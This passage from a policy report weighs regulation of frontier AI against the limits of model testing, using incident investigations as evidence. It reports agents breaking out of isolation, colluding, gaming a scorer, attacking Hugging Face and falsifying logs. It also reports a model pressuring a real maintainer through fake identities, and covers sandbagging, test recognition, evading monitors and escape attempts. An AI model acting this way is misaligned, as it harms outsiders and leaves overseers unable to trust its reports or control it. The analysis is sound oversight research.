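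If the companies coordinate a slowdown, they may break competition law. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A statute that required the slowdown would solve both problems within the United States.

### Regulating what people do with AI

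Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against regulating models themselves in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They also think that most of the risk depends on how people use a model, and that regulators will have time to respond as those uses spread.

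Their argument about misuse does not depend on that forecast. A request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks the same to a model whether it comes from an accountant or a fraudster. The harm comes from the false invoice or malicious link that the fraudster adds later. An email filter can check the link and a bank can question the payment, so they are better placed than the model to stop the fraud. These defences also work when the fraudster writes the email without AI or uses a foreign model that no domestic regulator has tested.

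Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. A hospital can keep offline backups and practise working without its computers. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. Neither measure requires predicting what the next model can do. But rules that limit powerful AI to a few licensed companies could make society more fragile, because a flaw in one company's model would affect everyone who relied on it.

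Existing regulators also know the harms in their own fields. A lender that discriminates against women breaks the law whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a frontier model made the decision. The regulator can measure the disparity by comparing thousands of loans, which is much easier than measuring how dangerous a model is in general. Regulators can also apply existing laws quickly. Italy's privacy authority used data protection law to restrict ChatGPT about four months after its 2022 release, while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act.

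Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, accepts part of this argument. She calls rules that cover too many models a "compliance tax", because developers pay for audits and reports on models that pose no catastrophic risk. She thinks laws on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data should govern how people use a system, as Colorado's law on automated decisions does. But she would keep a separate, narrow law for the few models with exceptional capabilities.

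The Trump administration's objection is mainly economic. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds. Swenson reports that Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves but has become more open to guardrails.

Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified the limits of their argument in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote in 2025 with Lifland and other members of the AI Futures Project. The two sides agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that transparency and auditing are useful, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company. This would happen before there was any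 public use to regulate.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing whether general law can deal with a frontier developer after something has gone wrong. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state relies on the same Unfair Competition Law as the nonprofits, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

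The state mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable, so it does not have to prove how dangerous OpenAI's models are in general. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, yet removed safeguards during testing and ran them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. A court can check these claims against emails, logs and the company's policies.

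OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The court has not decided the case. If California wins, a nineteenth-century nuisance law will have covered conduct that fell below the reporting threshold of the state's own AI law.

The case also shows how much a lawsuit depends on information. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint alleges that the company responded mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A regulator with inspection powers might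 have learned of some of these incidents before the attack.

If the lawsuit succeeded and the judge ordered OpenAI to monitor its training runs and isolate its test systems, the order would also regulate how the company develops models. It would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have written it without the help of a regulator's technical staff. The attack happened during testing, so rules for customers could not have prevented it.

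### Harms that are too large, hidden or permanent

Liability deters a company only as far as the company expects to pay:

expected liability = chance of harm × chance that a claim succeeds × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, for an expected harm of $10 billion a year. If the developer has $50 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being held liable for the damage, its expected liability is $250 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would be worth buying for society, but liability alone would give the developer no financial reason to buy it.

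Compulsory insurance could narrow the difference, as it does for nuclear operators. But insurers would have to price a catastrophe without a record of past losses, so they would face the same evaluation gap. Legislators could also require developers to hold more capital, but no company can hold enough to compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic.

Liability is weaker still when nobody can trace the harm. If a criminal group uses three models and ordinary software to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which model provided the important help. Resilience works better in such cases because a hospital can restore its records from a backup no matter who encrypted them. Resilience is much less useful against irreversible harm. A society can prepare for a pandemic with vaccines and protective equipment, but it cannot bring back people who die before these supplies arrive, and a court cannot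 compensate them.

Even supporters of liability may therefore want rules that apply earlier. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation, but that this liability would not be enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A court deciding what counts as reasonable care would also have to ask which tests a careful developer would have run, so lawsuits may only postpone the argument over test results until after the harm.

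### Which mistake costs more

Without reliable tests, a government will sometimes hold back a safe model and sometimes allow a dangerous one. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the cost of holding back a safe model, and D the cost of releasing a dangerous one. If holding the model back prevents the harm, the government should do so when:

p × D > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + D)

If a delay costs $2 billion in lost benefits and a dangerous release costs $198 billion, the government should hold the model back whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If a dangerous release would cost only $18 billion, the threshold rises to 10%.

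Supporters of a pause argue that the harm D could be almost unlimited, because people cannot recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. In their view, even a small probability p would then justify waiting. They see the losses from delay as mostly temporary, since a safe model will still be useful next year. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. He does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two.

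People who prefer to regulate how AI is used object that this reasoning could stop almost any new technology, because someone can always imagine an unlimited harm and nobody can prove that its probability is zero. They want evidence about the probability before they accept an estimate of large harm. They also argue that the harm from a licensing system would go beyond the lost sales of one product, because it would delay every later model, protect large companies from competitors and deprive defenders of useful tools.

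Some harms from delay are also permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian governments will build powerful AI first if democracies stop. Yet he calls building too fast "reckless". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That leaves the burden of proof on those who think safe development is impossible, whereas Barnett and Thiergart would put it on Anthropic.

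The case for waiting is strongest where a developer cannot undo a release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot get the copies back. If it offers the model only through its own service, it can add a filter or withdraw the model after the first signs of harm, so allowing the release and watching what happens is more reasonable. But this assumes that the developer notices the harm in time and still controls the model.

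## Whether tests reveal what a model would do in use

A government deciding whether to hold a model back needs to know how likely the model is to be dangerous. Developers, public evaluators and licensed auditors would all judge this largely from test results. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can show it, at least for models that act on their own.

Both sides can accept a test that finds danger. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, it can break into networks of that kind. The two sides disagree about how much a test shows when it finds no danger, because it may have missed something. The task may differ from the real danger, or the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Dangerous behaviour may also be too rare to appear in a small sample, or the model may have recognised the test and acted differently.

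### When failing the test does not rule out the harm

Testers rarely ask a model to commit the harm itself. They give it a proxy task, a safer exercise that they expect to need the same abilities. Barnett and Thiergart set out the condition under which failure at the proxy is reassuring:

if a model can do the harm, it can also do the proxy task

This is the same as saying that a model that fails the proxy cannot do the harm. That is false if there is even one way to do the harm without the tested skill.

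Suppose a regulator worries that a model could steal a hospital's patient records, and tests whether it can find flaws in the kind of software the hospital uses. A model that fails every test might still get the records by persuading an employee to send them. The regulator can add a test of persuasion, but then has to be sure that there is no other way to get the records.

The condition is easier to satisfy when the proxy is a basic skill that every route requires. A model that loses track of a ten-step plan is unlikely to complete a fifty-step attack by any method. Such tests could rule out the risk for weak models, but frontier models pass them, so regulators have to rely on harder and more specific tasks, for which the condition is less certain to hold.

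Adding more test questions does not reveal how a model would perform in use. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of new questions written in the same way. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, real tasks do not come from the same source as the test questions, so the prediction does not extend to them.

### Why a low score is only a lower bound

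A failed test proves only that the model did not succeed with the tools, time and instructions it had. For example, after an early test of GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability, other researchers gave the same model better tools and it did far better.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack and each attempt is independent, it will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time:

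1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A tester who allows a model one attempt at a task would underestimate what it could do for an attacker who can try many times without being noticed.

A model can also learn a missing skill during a task, for example from a manual it finds online. Barnett and Thiergart note that this makes partial competence hard to interpret. A model that narrowly fails every step of an attack when tested on them separately may look safe, yet learn enough during a longer task to complete them all.

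A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging. Testers can counter this with extra training that rewards the model for doing its best, but only where they have examples of good answers to train on, which they lack for a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

Testers have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model that never refuses, but these advantages disappear if somebody steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

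Stronger elicitation can also make a test more dangerous. To measure models' maximum ability in its hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used to give them open internet access and switch off the developers' misuse filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, both choices contributed to an incident in July 2026 in which models under test targeted real people. These choices also made the test less like ordinary use. A regulator may therefore need one test of what a model can do and another, under normal conditions, of how it tends to behave.

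### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a single dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that clean result is (1 − p)^1,000. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If a model completes 1,000 test trials with no failures, a regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if people use the model a billion times, a rate of 0.3% means 3 million failures. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no failures is three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

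Tests of long, complex tasks often have far fewer than 1,000 trials. In the British tests that led to the July incident, seven models made 122 runs. Five of the models did nothing wrong, but they made only 44 of the runs, an average of about nine each. Nine runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. In the British tests, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. If one agent's misconduct can spread to others, 1,000 separate trials cannot show how often a connected group will fail.

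The trials must also resemble real use. Testing a model on a thousand polite requests for recipes doesn't show how an agent behaves after failing at a difficult task for ten hours. Choosing the right comparison is hard even with many records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases of similar or worse severity.

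Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither rate measures how likely Claude is to misbehave when it has the opportunity. In the larger search, an automatic first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on only about 2% of the transcripts. In most of the transcripts it filtered out, Claude probably had no outside system to attack. A developer could quote the lower rate accurately and still give a regulator a misleading impression of safety.

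### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, running more tests makes the measured rate of a behavior more precise but no closer to the rate in use. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 20% of the situations it considers real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test situations and 10% of real ones, testers will measure an attack rate of 2%, but the rate in use will be 18%.

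This affects tests of alignment most. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits set for it. To find out what a model will do, a tester has to create an opportunity for misconduct that the model takes seriously. UK AISI calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do.

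In 2025 the institute placed Anthropic models in simulated jobs as coding assistants in an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage. One of the models, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could distinguish test scenarios from real use when asked. A model's not mentioning a test is therefore weak evidence that it has not recognized one.

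After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, a larger British study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each model received a hacking exercise with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the computers and websites, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and read its written reasoning to see why it went ahead or stopped.

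| Model | Tried to deliver an attack on an outsider | Main reason given for not attacking | Stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
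| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did attack. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, which is more reassuring.

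But the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at noticing when they are being tested and behaving well then. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

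Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret, although its simulated attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. A regulator therefore cannot allow for awareness by adjusting every score upwards.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* how evaluators must work out what a model that detects it is being watched would do when it is not.

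### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of what the agents did and why. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI.

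OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

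Failing the test did not show that these agents were harmless. An agent given an impossible task could not pass honestly, however capable it was, yet hundreds of agents together broke into a real company. A regulator who saw only their scores might have underestimated the danger.

METR judged that the group also achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Capability tests that run one agent at a time would miss this. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Their decisions were not independent, so a regulator cannot use the figure to estimate how often a single agent would attack a company.

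These agents knew that a program would grade their work, and this encouraged them to cheat. Recognising a test may improve a model's behaviour when the model expects someone to judge its conduct, but worsen it when only the final answer seems to count.

The agents also falsified records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. The falsifications METR noticed were small trials, but its automatic search missed some cases, and METR could not rule out more extensive ones. An evaluator who relies on a model's own logs therefore has to check that the model could not alter them.

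METR's findings do not give a failure rate for ordinary use. METR did not study whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse under other conditions, or how training produced the behaviour. It could not run new tests on the internal model most involved, and it used AI tools of uneven reliability for much of the reading. The impossible tasks also put unusual pressure on the agents, though people who use agents at work will sometimes give them impossible tasks too.

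### The British incident and its replays

The UK AISI incident began during a comparison of two simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

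In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour, and its investigation found no resulting harm. The institute has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

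The test conditions explain part of what happened. Some instructions were wrong and led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The institute had not told it to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

Mythos 5 had also described the people it targeted as simulated. If that mistake had caused the attack, better information should have prevented it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident with simulated websites. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 steps. In separate runs, they asked it whether an attack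 would be harmful and whether it was allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

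Asking a model which actions would be wrong is an easy and common test, but here it would have given false reassurance. In the replays, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

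The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models made, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. Their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

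Models may have recognised the replays as artificial, and the researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it did so too often. All the scenarios involved hacking exercises, so they provide no failure rate for office work or customer service. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

The incident weakens a common excuse for bad test results, that the model knew it was in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

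### What tests have caught

UK AISI argues that its tests are meant to find such behaviour. The incident was an accident, but it revealed a problem that the institute could then study safely. Mythos 5 also behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in both the simulations and the live runs. It attacked in 60% of the simulations and misbehaved in 21% of the live runs, compared with 7% and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This consistency is encouraging, though the researchers designed the simulations after the incident and modelled them on it.

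A test is more convincing when it precedes a similar real event. Anthropic's researchers had used simulations to study agentic misalignment, in which an agent turns against people's interests while pursuing its task. Anthropic now cites as a warning sign a real case in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a popular software library. He had rejected the agent's code, and the agent was trying to change his mind. Simulations can therefore identify a kind of misconduct that later occurs in use, even if they cannot predict how often.

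A regulator can make some decisions without knowing how often people would misuse a model. If a test shows that a model can plan an attack on a water company, the developer can restrict that use without knowing whether one customer in a thousand or one in a million would try it. Barnett and Thiergart agree that tests are useful in this way when they find a dangerous capability, and that such findings can help build support for stricter rules. They object to treating a test that finds no dangerous capability as proof of safety.

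Other evidence suggests that developers need to keep monitoring models after pre-release tests. Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviours emerged only during monitored internal use. It concludes that developers should still test models before release, but should also release them in stages and keep monitoring them.

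Monitoring covers real use, so nobody has to guess whether a test resembles it. But it finds a problem only after the model has started to act. Apollo Research objects that tests shortly before release come too late. The same objection applies to monitoring, which would therefore also have to begin during training.

### Looking inside the model

Most of what investigators know about the agents' motives in both July incidents comes from the agents' written reasoning, the notes a model produces as it works through a task. These notes can be misleading. For example, in another incident, which Anthropic investigated, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model had written a justification for it. Models may also write down less of their important reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2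 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Interpretability researchers try to address this problem by examining the calculations inside a model. When a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that tend to appear with a particular idea, such as deception, and some tools translate the patterns into ordinary language. A monitor can then look for signs of deception even if the model's output contains no mention of it.

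*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, describes how an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the correct answer to a question it was supposed to work out for itself. The model submitted that answer but widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look implausibly precise. Its internal activity at the time included patterns that researchers associate with avoiding suspicion. A tester who saw only the answer might have counted it as honest work. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

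Internal inspection might also help with evaluation awareness. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by an interpretability researcher, names Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an important influence. If researchers can find the internal activity that occurs when a model recognizes a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. This would be more informative than asking the model whether it noticed the test. But suppressing the activity might also disturb other parts of the model's thinking, so researchers would have to check that any worse behavior was not just the result of confusion.

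Interpretability tools are still limited. A pattern that often appears with deception may also appear when a model reads a detective story, and a deceptive model may use a pattern nobody has identified. Researchers have also become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the Google DeepMind team's move towards more practical goals, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey says it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because models' written reasoning may become less revealing.

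A regulator could reasonably treat a warning from such a tool as grounds for closer investigation, but the absence of a warning would not be enough to clear a model. Outside evaluators would also need access to the model's activations, which ordinary customers do not have. Without that access, they would have to rely on the developer's tools and its account of what those tools found.

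## Whether testing can keep up with model releases

A test can measure the right thing and still be useless to a regulator. Models may improve until they all pass it, or testers may have too little time with a new model to run it. The law may also require a test that stopped being informative a year earlier. Giving testers more time doesn't help if every recent model already passes. They would then need a better test, but that doesn't help if the law names the old one.

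### How long a hacking test stays informative

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin gave the agents extra training and help from human experts. It also sells AI-run security testing, so it has a reason to advertise the result.

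But other testers have found much the same. Irregular, a lab that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, uses short tasks that each isolate one skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on both the tasks for attacking networks and those for finding and exploiting software flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 94% and 85% respectively.

The UK's AI Security Institute began moving away from public hacking puzzles early. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and did little to represent the monitoring that real defenders do. The institute instead built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to plan an attack, complete many steps in order and recover when one fails.

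In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version did better and also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The AI Security Institute then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one.

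| Simulated network | Deliberate weak route? | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
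| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months spent on the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, not AI attackers with human ones.

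The task was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute switched off OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also let the models reach more internal systems at the start than the institute intended, although they still had no passwords. In other ways the task was harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real employees, so there were fewer ways in. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The next version of the test will separately assess attacks from outside the network and attacks by someone already inside it.

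A regulator would learn less from these scores than their size suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, while its successor succeeded every time. The range went from too hard to too easy in one generation of models, without producing the intermediate scores that show which of two models is better. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts leave the true success rate uncertain, because a model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would achieve that about 7% of the time.

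The two models that passed still differ in cost. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in at about 40% of its predecessor's cost. Slater therefore wants new benchmarks to measure effort and cost. Cost also directly affects risk because it determines how many attempts a criminal group can afford.

### Four days with a new model

Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Testers can run many attempts at the same time, but they cannot shorten each one. If a model needs nearly two days per run, as GPT-6 Astra did, and testers find a mistake in the setup on the third day, they have no time to start again.

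Some other evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single access point with other testing groups, and the developer limits its use. If a test consisted of 1,000 runs of 2 million tokens each, and the developer allowed 200,000 tokens a minute, the test would take about a week. If four groups shared that allowance equally, each would need about four weeks to run the same test.

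The nonprofit METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its best-known evaluation on a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first connect the model to software that gives it tools, then use a small set of practice tasks to find the setup in which it performs best. Next, they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs could finish in a day, but in practice the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious successes for cheating. METR does not have the capacity to do this for every model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not measured.

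By this standard, the period of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409 is long enough to run an existing test properly but far too short to build a new one like Zero Energy. Evaluators therefore have to guess months in advance how capable the next model will be. If they guess too low, the test will be too easy, and a longer period would only let them run it more times.

Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a "hard mode" of a popular hacking benchmark responsibly, his team would have to buy details of zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of the American testing centre's annual budget. They might not stay useful for long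 either, because once the software maker fixes a flaw and publishes the details, the next model may learn the answer in training.

One frontier developer told Canal that its model could simply use the open internet to find new flaws. That would save money, but it would set a capable hacking model to work on software people depend on. Open internet access had already contributed to the British testing incident in July.

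Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks the testing windows are short, access is limited and costs are high because developers grant access voluntarily. A legal minimum for access would make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill, but a regulator would have to specify computing and usage limits as well as the number of days. Otherwise, a developer could comply by giving testers a month of access that is too slow to be useful.

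### Testing before training ends

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, would test models earlier rather than for longer. In a post that Axios quotes, he wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argues that a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or the company's own tests. The attack on Hugging Face took place during one of these internal tests.

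Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. A company could run a short set of tests on each one and order a fuller examination whenever the scores jumped. If training lasted three months and the company tested every two weeks, outside evaluators would have about six sets of results before the model was finished. They could see which abilities were improving fastest and start building harder tests for those.

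However, an early checkpoint can understate what the finished model will do, because later training teaches it to use tools and follow instructions. Claude Mythos Preview may be an example. Its later version completed The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, but each had only ten attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. Early testing can therefore give useful warning of a capability but does little to rule one out in the final model.

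Developers already do some of this. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out its highest category of hacking risk. According to its safety overview of the model, OpenAI also adopted an alignment evaluation that a model must complete before staff can use it, and began monitoring everything its agents do internally, including their written reasoning. Both measures address harm before release, but OpenAI runs them itself, and an evaluation before internal use comes too late for anything that goes wrong in training.

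Earlier testing also requires secure test environments, which are getting harder to build. Slater has seen models try to escape onto the cloud systems that run the tests, using whatever digital keys they can find. Chan says that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard for people to contain something much smarter than they are.

### How far models move while a rule stays the same

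The most widely used estimate of how fast models improve comes from METR. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. It reflects how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

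METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It has since grown faster. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

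If task length doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t/d)

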